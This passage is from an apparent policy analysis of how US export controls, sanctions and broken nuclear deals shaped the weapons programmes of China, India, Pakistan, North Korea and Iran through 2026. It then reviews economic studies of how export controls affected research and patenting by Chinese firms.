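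Cooperation resumed after Britain had shown that it could develop nuclear weapons without American help. Britain tested hydrogen bombs in 1957 and 1958, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 made Washington keener to pool Western science. In 1958 Congress allowed the government to share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, and Britain and the United States signed an agreement that July. Britain soon adopted American designs, and in the 1960s it bought American missiles for its submarines. The cut-off had made Britain more independent for about twelve years, but Britain then chose to depend on the United States again. The 1958 law also gave other allies a reason to build a bomb, since they could get American designs only after making progress on their own.

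### China's first bomb

The Soviet Union helped China's nuclear weapons programme but later withdrew its support. Mao Zedong's government decided to build a bomb in 1955, after American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the first Taiwan Strait crisis. In October 1957, Moscow agreed to provide a sample bomb and technical data. According to Kroenig, from 1958 to 1960 it supplied essential parts for an enrichment plant at Lanzhou and a reprocessing plant at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians. He attributes this help partly to Soviet fears of an American attack on China, which a Chinese bomb might deter.

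The alliance between China and the Soviet Union was already deteriorating, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was negotiating a nuclear test ban with the United States. In June 1959 the Soviet Union wrote to China that it would not send the sample bomb for the time being. In the summer of 1960 it recalled all its advisers from China, and many took their blueprints with them. Chinese scientists had to work out the missing parts of the plant designs and develop the weapon themselves.

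China had already decided to build a bomb before the cut-off, but the cut-off changed how the government saw the programme. Chinese officials gave the bomb the code name 596, after the year and month of the Soviet letter. In 1961, during a severe famine, some leaders wanted to slow or suspend work on advanced weapons, but the programme's supporters won the argument. Resentment of Moscow helped their case, but China also still had its original reason to fear the United States, and the Soviet Union had become another powerful adversary.

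Earlier Soviet help also affected which kind of bomb China built. The enrichment plant at Lanzhou was further advanced than the plutonium facilities at Jiuquan, so Chinese leaders concentrated on uranium and postponed the plutonium reactor. On 16 October 1964 China tested a uranium device made with material from Lanzhou, whereas most other nuclear powers had used plutonium for their first test. If the Soviet Union had refused to help from the start, China would have had to choose a route and build the plants without proven equipment, and the test would probably have come later. By 1960 Moscow could no longer withhold the most valuable part of its assistance, because China already had the main equipment and enough trained people to finish the work.

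## Four nuclear histories: India, Pakistan, North Korea and Iran

Moscow withdrew its help four years after China had decided to build a bomb, so the withdrawal cannot have caused the decision. A case history can establish the order of events in this way and record the reasons leaders gave at the time. A regression, which looks for an average pattern across many countries, usually does neither. If a country comes under sanctions and tests a bomb in the same decade, a historian can check whether its government had approved the test before the sanctions began.

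It is hard to be sure why leaders made their nuclear decisions, because they say what suits them and keep many of the relevant documents secret. These four cases also cannot show how often American policy works. India, Pakistan and North Korea built nuclear weapons and Iran came close, but the cases leave out South Korea and Taiwan, which gave way to American pressure. The four histories can still show whether American restrictions came before the decisions that critics blame on them, and what happened to each programme afterwards.

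### India

With foreign help, India acquired the means to make a bomb. Canada supplied a research reactor called CIRUS, which started up in 1960, and the United States supplied its heavy water. In 1964 India completed its own reprocessing plant.

China gave India a motive in the same years. It defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear device in October 1964. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri then allowed Indian scientists to study a nuclear explosion, officially for peaceful purposes. India also sought a security guarantee, but an envoy who visited Moscow and Washington in 1967 came home without a firm one. The next year India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

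Indira Gandhi approved the test of 18 May 1974. Few people took part in the decision and they left few written records, so historians disagree about how much weight she gave to China, prestige and her falling popularity at home. American sanctions cannot have been a cause, because the United States was still selling India reactor fuel.

Miller argues that the test hardened American policy by persuading officials that one new nuclear power would lead to others. Coe, in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, suggests that it also exposed a gap in the existing rules. Canada stopped its nuclear aid within days. The United States went on supplying fuel for two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai, until a 1978 law required buyers to open all their nuclear plants to inspection. India refused, and complained that Washington had promised in 1963 to supply the fuel for thirty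 years. After President Carter's last shipments, the two governments agreed in 1982 that France would supply it instead.

India slowly replaced the other help it had lost. Canadian engineers had left a power reactor in Rajasthan unfinished, and India completed it without them in 1981. Indian engineers built more reactors of the same type and a larger research reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985. India had promised Canada and the United States to use CIRUS only for peaceful purposes, but it had made no such promise about Dhruva, which became a main source of plutonium for its weapons. The cut-off thus made the weapons programme more independent. It did more damage to India's electricity supply than to its weapons programme. The government had planned for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 but had less than 3,000 that year, although shortages of money also contributed.

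The cut-off does not seem to have hurried India towards a bomb. India did not test again for 24 years, and it appears to have ordered deliverable weapons only in about 1989, when Pakistan was close to having its own. In December 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for a test, and Prime Minister Narasimha Rao postponed the test after Washington objected.

In May 1998 a new government under Atal Bihari Vajpayee, whose party had campaigned for nuclear weapons, hid its preparations better and announced five tests. Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton that India faced a nuclear-armed China and a Pakistan that China had helped. Indian officials also felt that time was short because they expected growing pressure to join a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which had opened for signature in 1996. American-backed diplomacy may therefore have brought the tests forward, although that diplomacy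 aimed to ban testing, not to restrict the sale of technology.

American law then required sanctions, which cut off most aid and arms sales and led Washington to oppose World Bank loans. India raised about $4 billion within months by selling bonds to Indians abroad. President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions in September 2001.

In 2005 President Bush offered India civil nuclear trade, although India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India agreed to open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and to continue its pause in nuclear testing. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept inspection of all its nuclear activities. Indian power reactors were then running at about half their capacity because they lacked uranium, so the export rules were still limiting India's nuclear power output 34 years after its first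 test. Imports eased the shortage and let India keep more of its own uranium for weapons.

The exemption showed other governments that a state could build a bomb, wait and regain access to nuclear trade. But few could expect the same treatment, because American officials wanted India as a counterweight to China.

If suppliers had never cut India off, it would probably have had more nuclear power sooner but still have built the bomb, mainly because of China and Pakistan. A firm security guarantee against China in the 1960s might have made more difference, but India's policy of staying out of alliances would have made one hard to accept.

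### Pakistan

In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a war that turned Pakistan's eastern half into Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, told his scientists at a meeting in Multan in January 1972 that he wanted a bomb. The meeting took place two years before India's nuclear test and four years before the Symington Amendment. Pakistan belonged to two American-backed alliances, but they had not prevented its defeat in 1971, and the United States had stopped arms sales to both sides when Pakistan fought India in 1965.

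Washington first tried to withhold the technology. Pakistan had agreed to buy a reprocessing plant from France, and in 1976 Secretary of State Henry Kissinger offered it attack aircraft if it dropped the purchase. Bhutto refused. The United States then pressed France, which backed out in 1978. This blocked the plutonium route to a bomb for about twenty years, since Pakistan did not start its first reactor for producing weapons plutonium until 1998.

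Pakistan already had another route. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch company, returned home in 1975 with centrifuge designs, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms whose governments did not yet control exports of those parts. The United States cut off aid in 1977 over the French plant and again in April 1979 over enrichment, but Pakistan continued its programme.

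In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years and 40 F-16 fighters, and Congress waived the enrichment sanctions. In 1984 Reagan warned Zia not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. American intelligence later concluded that Pakistan had exceeded that limit, and the aid continued.

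Congress tried to restore the threat in 1985 with the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certificates through 1989. In October 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, Bush declined to sign. Pakistan lost more than half a billion dollars a year in aid, and the United States kept 28 F-16s that Pakistan had ordered.

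Pakistani leaders learned from the waivers and the later cut-off that Washington would overlook their programme only while it needed them. This gave them little reason to stop. Giving up the bomb in 1990 would have meant relying again on a supplier that had just cut them off, with a hostile and stronger India next door. The sanctions may have led to some restraint, since Pakistan appeared to stop making weapons-grade uranium for several years after 1991, but it kept the material it had.

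After India's tests in May 1998, Clinton offered Pakistan aid and a solution to the F-16 dispute if it did not test. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif ordered tests on 28 May. Pakistan's experience since 1990 probably made the American offer harder to believe, but Sharif also faced strong public demand to match India. In September 2001 the United States needed Pakistan's help for another war in Afghanistan and waived the sanctions again.

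Without the waivers of the 1980s, Pakistan would have had less money and more difficulty buying parts, and it might have taken longer to build a bomb. But it had already continued its programme through the aid cuts of 1977 and 1979, when it did not yet have a bomb to protect. American tolerance of the programme may have done more harm outside Pakistan, because Khan was building up the network that later sold centrifuge technology abroad.

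### North Korea

Outsiders do not know when North Korea's leaders decided to build a bomb, but they can see several motives. The United States had threatened to use nuclear weapons in the Korean War and kept them in South Korea until 1991. South Korea had grown far richer than the North, and in 1990 the Soviet Union, the North's main protector, established diplomatic relations with Seoul.

Export controls could do little to stop North Korea's early programme. In 1986 the country started a small reactor at Yongbyon that followed a published British design and ran on natural uranium and graphite. It also began building a reprocessing plant and two larger reactors. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because Moscow made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, but Moscow never delivered them. When inspectors arrived in 1992, their samples suggested that North Korea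 had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several bombs, and the Clinton administration considered attacking the site.

The two governments instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant, stopped work on the larger reactors and let inspectors watch the site. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two light-water power reactors by a target date of 2003 and supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The two governments also promised to take steps towards normal relations.

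Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks later. The oil often arrived late, Washington eased few sanctions before 2000, and builders poured the first concrete for the power reactors only in August 2002. By then American intelligence had concluded that North Korea was secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. An American envoy confronted North Korean officials in October, and the consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, almost certainly using plutonium from Yongbyon.

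In a commentary for CNAS, Miller credits the deal with freezing the plutonium programme for eight years. He accepts that the enrichment work violated its spirit, but points out that the work followed repeated American delays. The timing only partly supports him, because North Korea seems to have begun its purchases in the second half of the 1990s, when the oil was already arriving late but the reactors were not due for years. North Korea may have made the purchases in case the Americans broke their word, or it may never have meant to give up the bomb.

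Abandoning the deal did harm in either case. North Korea was probably years away from producing a bomb with enriched uranium in 2002, but it could reprocess the fuel rods within months. Washington responded to cheating on uranium by giving up the limits on plutonium, which was the faster route to a bomb. The freeze did have one lasting benefit. American officials had expected the two larger reactors to produce enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but the sites decayed and North Korea never finished them.

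Later talks also broke down. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons in return for aid and assurances that the United States would not attack it. Four days earlier the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the Macau authorities soon froze about $25 million. North Korea boycotted the talks and carried out its first test the following year. After it got the money back in 2007, it shut the Yongbyon reactor and then blew up its cooling tower. But it would not accept the inspections Washington wanted and tested again in 2009.

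By September 2017 North Korea had tested six devices. According to Saunders and colleagues, most nuclear experts, including Miller, thought in 2018 that it was too late to persuade the country to disarm. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close Yongbyon if the United Nations lifted its main economic sanctions. President Trump refused, partly because the offer left out other nuclear sites.

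If both sides had kept the freeze, North Korea would have had far less plutonium in 2006, and perhaps too little to risk a test. It could still have continued enriching uranium. In November 2010 it showed American visitors a plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The freeze would probably have delayed the bomb by several years, and would have prevented it only if the promised rewards had changed the government's mind in the meantime.

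### The Libyan example

North Korean officials often cite Libya as a reason not to disarm. From the late 1990s Muammar Gaddafi bought centrifuge parts and a weapon design from Khan's network. He gave up his nuclear programme in December 2003, after years of sanctions and nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. During those months American-led forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in Iraq, and Western authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. The United States removed the equipment and lifted most of its sanctions on Libya in 2004.

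Seven years later, NATO intervened from the air when Gaddafi's forces were about to attack rebels in Benghazi. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to leave the country defenceless. The rebels later overthrew and killed Gaddafi. North Korean diplomats repeated the argument in 2018, after John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, proposed Libya as a model for North Korea.

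Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 may help explain why Kim kept his weapons, but not why North Korea built them, since it had already tested two devices by then. Gaddafi might not have survived even if he had kept his nuclear programme, because in 2003 most of his centrifuge parts were still in crates and his engineers had made little progress. But another leader considering a similar offer can see that the promises made to Gaddafi in 2003 did not protect him.

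### Iran before the American withdrawal

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah with American encouragement. The revolutionary government that replaced him in 1979 neglected it at first, then revived it during the war with Iraq, which was using chemical weapons against Iranian troops. In 1987 Iran bought centrifuge drawings from Khan's network.

The United States pressed other countries not to sell Iran nuclear technology. Iranian officials still cite refusals to sell as a reason for Iran to make its own fuel, and they often mention an enrichment company based in France that never supplied Iran, although Iran owned a share in it. The refusals may explain why Iran wanted an enrichment plant, but they don't explain the secret work on warheads that American intelligence agencies believe Iran pursued until 2003.

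An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. The UN Security Council later told Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed four rounds of sanctions between December 2006 and June 2010. In February 2010, after talks about foreign fuel for a research reactor had failed, Iran began enriching to 20 per cent. It had a few hundred centrifuges in 2006 and about 19,000 in 2013. The sanctions did not stop this expansion, though Iran's leaders might have expanded the programme without them too.

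Sanctions did more to bring Iran to a deal once they targeted its oil exports. In 2012 Europe stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States penalised foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. The next year Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to negotiate. Washington also made a concession by accepting that Iran would keep some enrichment.

The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, agreed in July 2015, took effect in January 2016. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich with only about 5,000 of its oldest centrifuges. It shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium material to Russia. In return, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions. Critics objected that the limits on centrifuges would begin to lapse after ten years and those on uranium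 after fifteen, and that the agreement did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups.

The size of the stockpile mattered because enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent takes roughly 70 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The amount of uranium-235 in the permitted stock was only

202.8 × 0.0367 ≈ 7.4 kilograms

which is less than a third of the 25 kilograms that inspectors treat as roughly enough for one bomb.

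Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that Iran stayed within the uranium limits, although it slightly exceeded the limit on heavy water twice in 2016.

### Iran from 2018 to the strikes of 2025

Trump withdrew from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored all the American sanctions by November. Iran kept to the uranium limits for another year while European governments tried and failed to preserve its trade. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step on 8 May 2019 and had stopped implementing them altogether by 23 February 2021.

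| Date | Highest enrichment level | Stock of enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to May 2019 | 3.67% | Within the limit of 202.8 kg |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | Above the limit |
| Early 2021 | 20% | About 3,000 kg |
| April 2021 | 60% | About 3,200 kg |
| 17 May 2025 | 60% | 9,247.6 kg, including 408.6 kg at 60% |
| 13 June 2025 | 60% | 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg at 60% |

The last total is almost 49 times the limit in the agreement. The rise in enrichment level was even more serious, because enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent. The 440.9 kilograms contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, which is consistent with the Associated Press (2025) estimate that Iran could have made as many as 10 bombs from it.

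The American withdrawal removed Iran's main reason to accept the limits, but other events affected how quickly it went beyond them. Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. President Biden was negotiating a return to the agreement at the time. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, which Biden could not give, and the talks failed in 2022. After the IAEA's board censured Iran for not cooperating with inspectors, its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent more than doubled between November 2024 and May 2025.

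Even so, American intelligence agencies judged in March 2025 that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Iran had greatly increased its capacity to build one but, as far as the agencies knew, had not decided to do so.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran told the agency the same day that it planned to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold talks, and American aircraft struck three sites on 22 June. Before the attacks, the enrichment plants held more than 20,000 centrifuges. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports an estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000, leaving no identifiable way to produce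 weapons-grade uranium at those plants.

The attacks also ended inspections of Iran's most sensitive material. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. In August Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the 2015 agreement, began the procedure for restoring UN sanctions, and the sanctions returned on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the move as invalid.

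Earlier in September, Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. The IAEA (2025) reported on 19 November that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites. The next day the agency's board demanded full information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

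### Iran in late 2026

The United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The heavy fighting ended in April, and in June the two governments tried to settle their dispute over Iran's uranium. *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a draft memorandum that required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium. In return, Washington would waive its sanctions but not permanently end them.

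These promises were unequal because a president can cancel a waiver in a day, while Iran would need working centrifuges and time to enrich diluted uranium again. The memorandum did not last long enough to test either promise. Yeni Şafak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports that it collapsed after disagreements that included shipping through the Strait of Hormuz.

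In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the council in October that satellite monitoring had found no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the bombed sites, but that only a visit could confirm this (Arab News, *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*).

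According to the agency's report of 13 November, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, inspectors could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. They also had not seen the new plant at Isfahan. A senior diplomat quoted in Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) said the plant's location and status were unknown. Inspectors were visiting only the Bushehr power station. The strikes have therefore probably reduced Iran's ability to enrich uranium while making it much harder to know how close Iran is to a bomb.

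Iranian officials blame the attacks for the loss of inspections. In November they argued that Iran need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Some politicians want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One member of parliament told TASS that the strikes and the killing of Iranian scientists had "pushed" the country out of it (*Iran actually no longer NPT member after strikes on its nuclear facilities*). On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, called for a discussion of withdrawal. The foreign ministry replied that the government had not decided to withdraw and that Iran remained bound by the treaty (Fakti.bg, *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*).

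By early December, mediators from Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart negotiations, but Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal (Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*).

### Broken deals compared with sanctions

Critics of American policy argue that broken deals did more than sanctions to advance these programmes. The main bargains ended in different ways.

| Bargain | The other state's conduct | American conduct | What followed |
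|---|---|---|---|
| India, fuel supply, 1963 | Tested a device in 1974 with plutonium from another reactor | Stopped supplying fuel after 1980 | French fuel and more Indian-built reactors |
| Pakistan, aid package, 1981 | Continued its weapons programme | Paid until 1990, then cut off aid | Pakistan kept its weapons material and tested in 1998 |
| North Korea, Agreed Framework, 1994 | Froze plutonium, secretly pursued enrichment | Delayed rewards, ended oil supplies in 2002 | Reactor restarted, first test in 2006 |
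| Libya, disarmament, 2003 | Gave up its programme | Lifted sanctions, joined the 2011 air campaign | Gaddafi's overthrow |
| Iran, nuclear agreement, 2015 | Kept to the uranium limits until 2019 | Withdrew in 2018 | Enrichment to 60% |

North Korea and Iran are the best evidence for the critics' view. Each had accepted limits, checked by inspectors, on its most dangerous material, and each went far beyond them after its deal collapsed. India and Pakistan offer much less support, because neither had promised to permanently give up the option of building nuclear weapons in return for American fuel or aid.

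It is harder to show that the broken deals did more damage than sanctions. When Trump left the 2015 agreement he also restored American sanctions, so Iran could have been responding to either. The years from 2006 to 2013, when Iran faced growing sanctions and had no such agreement to lose, offer a rough comparison. Iran added far more centrifuges in those years than after 2018, but it never enriched uranium above 20 per cent, whereas after 2018 it reached 60 per cent. Some of that difference arose because by 2019 Iranian engineers had better centrifuges and more than a decade of experience enriching uranium.

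The comparison also leaves out how sanctions contributed to the deal. Without the oil sanctions of 2012, Iran might not have accepted the 2015 limits. Sanctions seem to have been most useful when Iran could end them by accepting limits, and Trump weakened that assurance when he left the agreement in 2018.

### The case that they would have advanced anyway

Opponents of the deals reply that these governments would have cheated or continued their programmes whatever Washington did. There is some evidence for this. North Korea pursued enrichment while it was taking American oil. Iran hid Natanz, and later a second enrichment plant at Fordow, until others exposed them. In 2018 Israeli agents took old files on weapons design that Iran had kept in a Tehran warehouse. The IAEA still has unanswered questions about undeclared nuclear material and activities at several places in Iran. When Trump withdrew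 from the 2015 deal, he argued that its limits would expire and leave Iran free to approach a bomb legally.

This evidence shows that Iran wanted to keep a weapons option and hide its past, but not that it was breaking the uranium limits before the United States withdrew. The uranium traces that inspectors found mostly related to work done before the agreement, and in June 2025 the board found that Iran had failed to cooperate since 2019. If the agreement had survived and Iran had kept to it, the country would have had no more than 202.8 kilograms of enriched uranium in June 2025, and that limit would have lasted until 2031. Iran might have expanded its programme afterwards, but from a much smaller stockpile.

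The opponents' view fits India and Pakistan better. Both governments took their first steps towards a bomb after losing wars, and before American sanctions had hurt them much. No bargain Washington offered would have removed China's threat to India or India's threat to Pakistan, so American reliability could have affected the speed and cost of their programmes more than the decision to build.

The deal's opponents were right that North Korea cheated, but a deal can delay a bomb even if the other side cheats. The inspectors at Yongbyon limited North Korea to a slow, secret route to a bomb, which its engineers had not completed when the deal ended.

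## What export controls did to innovation in Chinese firms

Export controls on China affect thousands of firms, so economists can compare those that lost access to American goods with similar firms that kept it. Historians can't do the same for Iran's nuclear programme after the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal, because no other country is similar enough. The results for China seem to conflict. Chinese firms did more research after the United States restricted some dual-use goods in 2007, but *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that firms on the Entity List later produced fewer and weaker patents.

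### The 2007 rule

In June 2007 BIS began to require a licence for 59 groups of products that had previously needed none, if the exporter knew or should have known that the buyer would use them for military purposes in China. The draft rule had covered 77 groups, but BIS dropped 18 after a review. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese firms had military ties, so they avoided the risk by not selling at all.

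Liu and colleagues compare affected firms, which had imported at least one of the 59 restricted products before 2007, with firms that had imported at least one of the 18 dropped products and none of the restricted ones. The two groups should be fairly alike, because both were buying products that American officials had considered restricting.

The study uses a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group hit by a policy with the change in a similar group that was not. Suppose the affected firms filed an average of 10 patents a year before the rule and 18 afterwards, while the comparison firms went from 8 to 13. A before-and-after comparison would credit the rule with 8 extra patents. But the comparison firms gained 5 without the rule, so the estimated effect is

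(18 − 10) − (13 − 8) = 3

The subtraction matters because patenting was rising all over China. According to Cao and colleagues, Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patent applications a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, even if they started at different levels.

With many firms and years, the same calculation becomes a regression:

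*y* = *β*(*A* × *P*) + firm effect + county-year effect + other factors

Here *y* is the outcome, such as a firm's patents in a given year, *A* is 1 for affected firms and *P* is 1 from 2007 onwards. The firm effect removes lasting differences between firms. The county-year effect removes anything that changed for all firms in one county in one year, such as a local subsidy. The coefficient *β* is the difference in differences after these adjustments.

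| Outcome, 2007 to 2013 | Change in affected firms relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Restricted goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Restricted goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
| R&D spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the restricted goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patents | +30.4% |

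Affected firms did not replace the lost American goods with imports from other countries. Privately owned firms accounted for most of the increase in research. To check whether firms were simply copying foreign inventions, which the Chinese patent office should reject, Liu and colleagues looked at the number of patents it granted and found that this rose too.

The 89.5 per cent fall in imports probably overstates the rule's effect on trade. The comparison firms had by definition imported none of the restricted goods before 2007, so their imports of those goods could only rise. An affected firm, however, might stop importing them for unrelated reasons, such as a change of product. At least part of the fall was real, because the restricted goods made up a smaller share of all Chinese imports from the United States after 2007. This bias does not affect the results for R&D and patents.

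The rise in patents is also more certain than the rise in R&D spending. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a firm of similar size, productivity and research record, the increase in patents remained but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant.

Among Chinese firms that supplied the restricted goods to affected importers, patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 per cent relative to comparison suppliers. The rise was from a very low base, as only about 2 per cent of suppliers had applied for any such patent in a typical year. It amounts to about 7 extra applications a year for every 100 suppliers, or roughly 95 a year across the 1,321 firms in the affected group.

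The supplier data also come from tax invoices for 2014, seven years after the rule. Importers may have started buying from some of these suppliers because the suppliers had developed good substitutes in the meantime. If so, the sample contains too many successful innovators, and the 361 per cent figure is too high.

Another possible explanation is the fifteen-year plan China adopted in 2006 to promote home-grown technology. The plan would distort the results only if it favoured the restricted products over the dropped ones. It may have, because BIS chose which products to restrict mainly by their military usefulness. The results hold when Liu and colleagues allow for state ownership, tariffs and trade in each industry, but none of these checks fully captures a government's preference for particular technologies.

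### Firms on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List usually covers everything a listed buyer might want that falls under American export rules.

In a World Bank paper, Cao and colleagues found 182 Entity List firms in an international patent database. They estimated the effect on those added between 2013 and 2019 by matching each with an unlisted Chinese firm in the same sector that had a similar patent record. After being listed, firms filed 9.9 per cent fewer patents than the matched firms. The fall was 14.0 per cent when Cao and colleagues adjusted for quality, measured by how often other patents cited each one in its first three years.

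The decline came entirely from firms that had previously worked with inventors in the United States. By some measures, other firms patented more. Listed firms named fewer American inventors on their later patents and more from advanced Asian economies such as Japan and South Korea. The decline was smaller for firms that already held many patents and for firms in sectors where Chinese technology was closer to the American level.

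These findings suggest that losing American colleagues harmed research more than losing American parts. However, the US Justice Department's China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage launched in 2018, also discouraged scientific cooperation. Cao and colleagues account for policies that affected a whole sector, but this campaign may have affected firms with American partners more than others. Some of the effects attributed to the Entity List may therefore have come from the campaign.

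Some of the decline may also reflect lost markets. Listed firms filed notably fewer patents abroad, and a company that can no longer sell in a country has less reason to patent there, even if its research is just as good.

Unlisted Chinese firms in the same technical fields as the listed firms also patented slightly less, as did firms in fields that build on those technologies. But firms in upstream fields, which supply the inventions those technologies draw on, patented slightly more. If the United States restricts semiconductor firms, for example, companies that use semiconductor inventions may lose a source of ideas, while companies that develop chipmaking materials or equipment may find new demand.

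### R&D spending and lost revenue

*Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) summarises several other studies that found firms did more research after the US added them to the Entity List. Anwar and colleagues (2024) and Shen and colleagues (2024) found increases in patents or in R&D as a share of assets. Hu and colleagues (2024), who studied 2013 to 2022, also found a higher R&D share but little or no change in the number of patents.

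Hayakawa and Yang point out that a firm's R&D spending can rise as a share of its assets without any extra research. If a firm spends 5 on R&D each year and its assets fall from 100 to 94, the share rises from 5 to 5.3 per cent. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022. After matching companies on the American export control list with similar companies not on it, they found that R&D spending did not clearly change while assets fell by about 6 per cent. When they used a second statistical method, they found no clear change in assets either, so shrinking assets are a plausible but unproven explanation for a higher R&D share.

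Government subsidies to the listed firms rose by about 23 per cent in the year they were listed. The increase went mainly to firms facing a presumption of denial, the stricter licensing policy. Firms under case-by-case review built up their inventories instead, probably because they feared a tighter ban. The subsidies and the inventories could both have kept research going for a time. The results extend only to the year after listing, which is too soon to show what happens when stocks run out.

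A study of listed companies also leaves out Huawei, the most prominent target, because its shares are not publicly traded. Huawei's R&D spending rose from 131.6 billion yuan in 2019, the year the United States added it to the Entity List, to 161.5 billion in 2022. But spending grew more slowly than before the controls, by 23 per cent in those three years compared with 70 per cent from 2015 to 2018. Sales and profits fell, so research took up a larger share of revenue.

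The financial damage to other listed firms also seems to have been severe. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 listed firms with similar unlisted firms, using data from 2012 to 2024. Over the five years after listing, the listed firms' revenue was 58 per cent lower, their employment 33 per cent lower and their assets 36 per cent lower. The revenue gap widened from 35 per cent in the first year to 82 per cent in the fifth, though the fifth-year figure covers only firms listed before 2020.

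The listed firms were no closer to insolvency by the usual financial measures, but the sample includes only firms that continued to report their accounts for at least three years, so it could miss firms that failed sooner. On the other hand, a listed firm may move business to a new company that is not on the list. Albertson and colleagues could not track such moves, so some of the missing revenue may have gone to related companies.

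Albertson and colleagues show how innovation might suffer later, although they do not measure it. Listed firms' cash holdings fell by 51 per cent, which suggests they were using savings to cover costs. A firm can maintain its laboratories this way for a few years, but then it needs new customers or more state help. The value of patents, licences and similar assets also fell sharply, then partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. Albertson and colleagues think new patents may explain the recovery.

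### Why the results differ

| Study | Restriction | Firms | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 59 product groups, from 2007 | Importers and their Chinese suppliers | More patents and probably more R&D |
| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, additions from 2013 to 2019 | Firms that patent regularly | Fewer and weaker patents |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, additions from 2018 to 2022 | Companies on Chinese stock exchanges | No clear change in R&D, more subsidies |
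| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, data to 2024 | Surviving public and private firms | Much lower revenue and employment |

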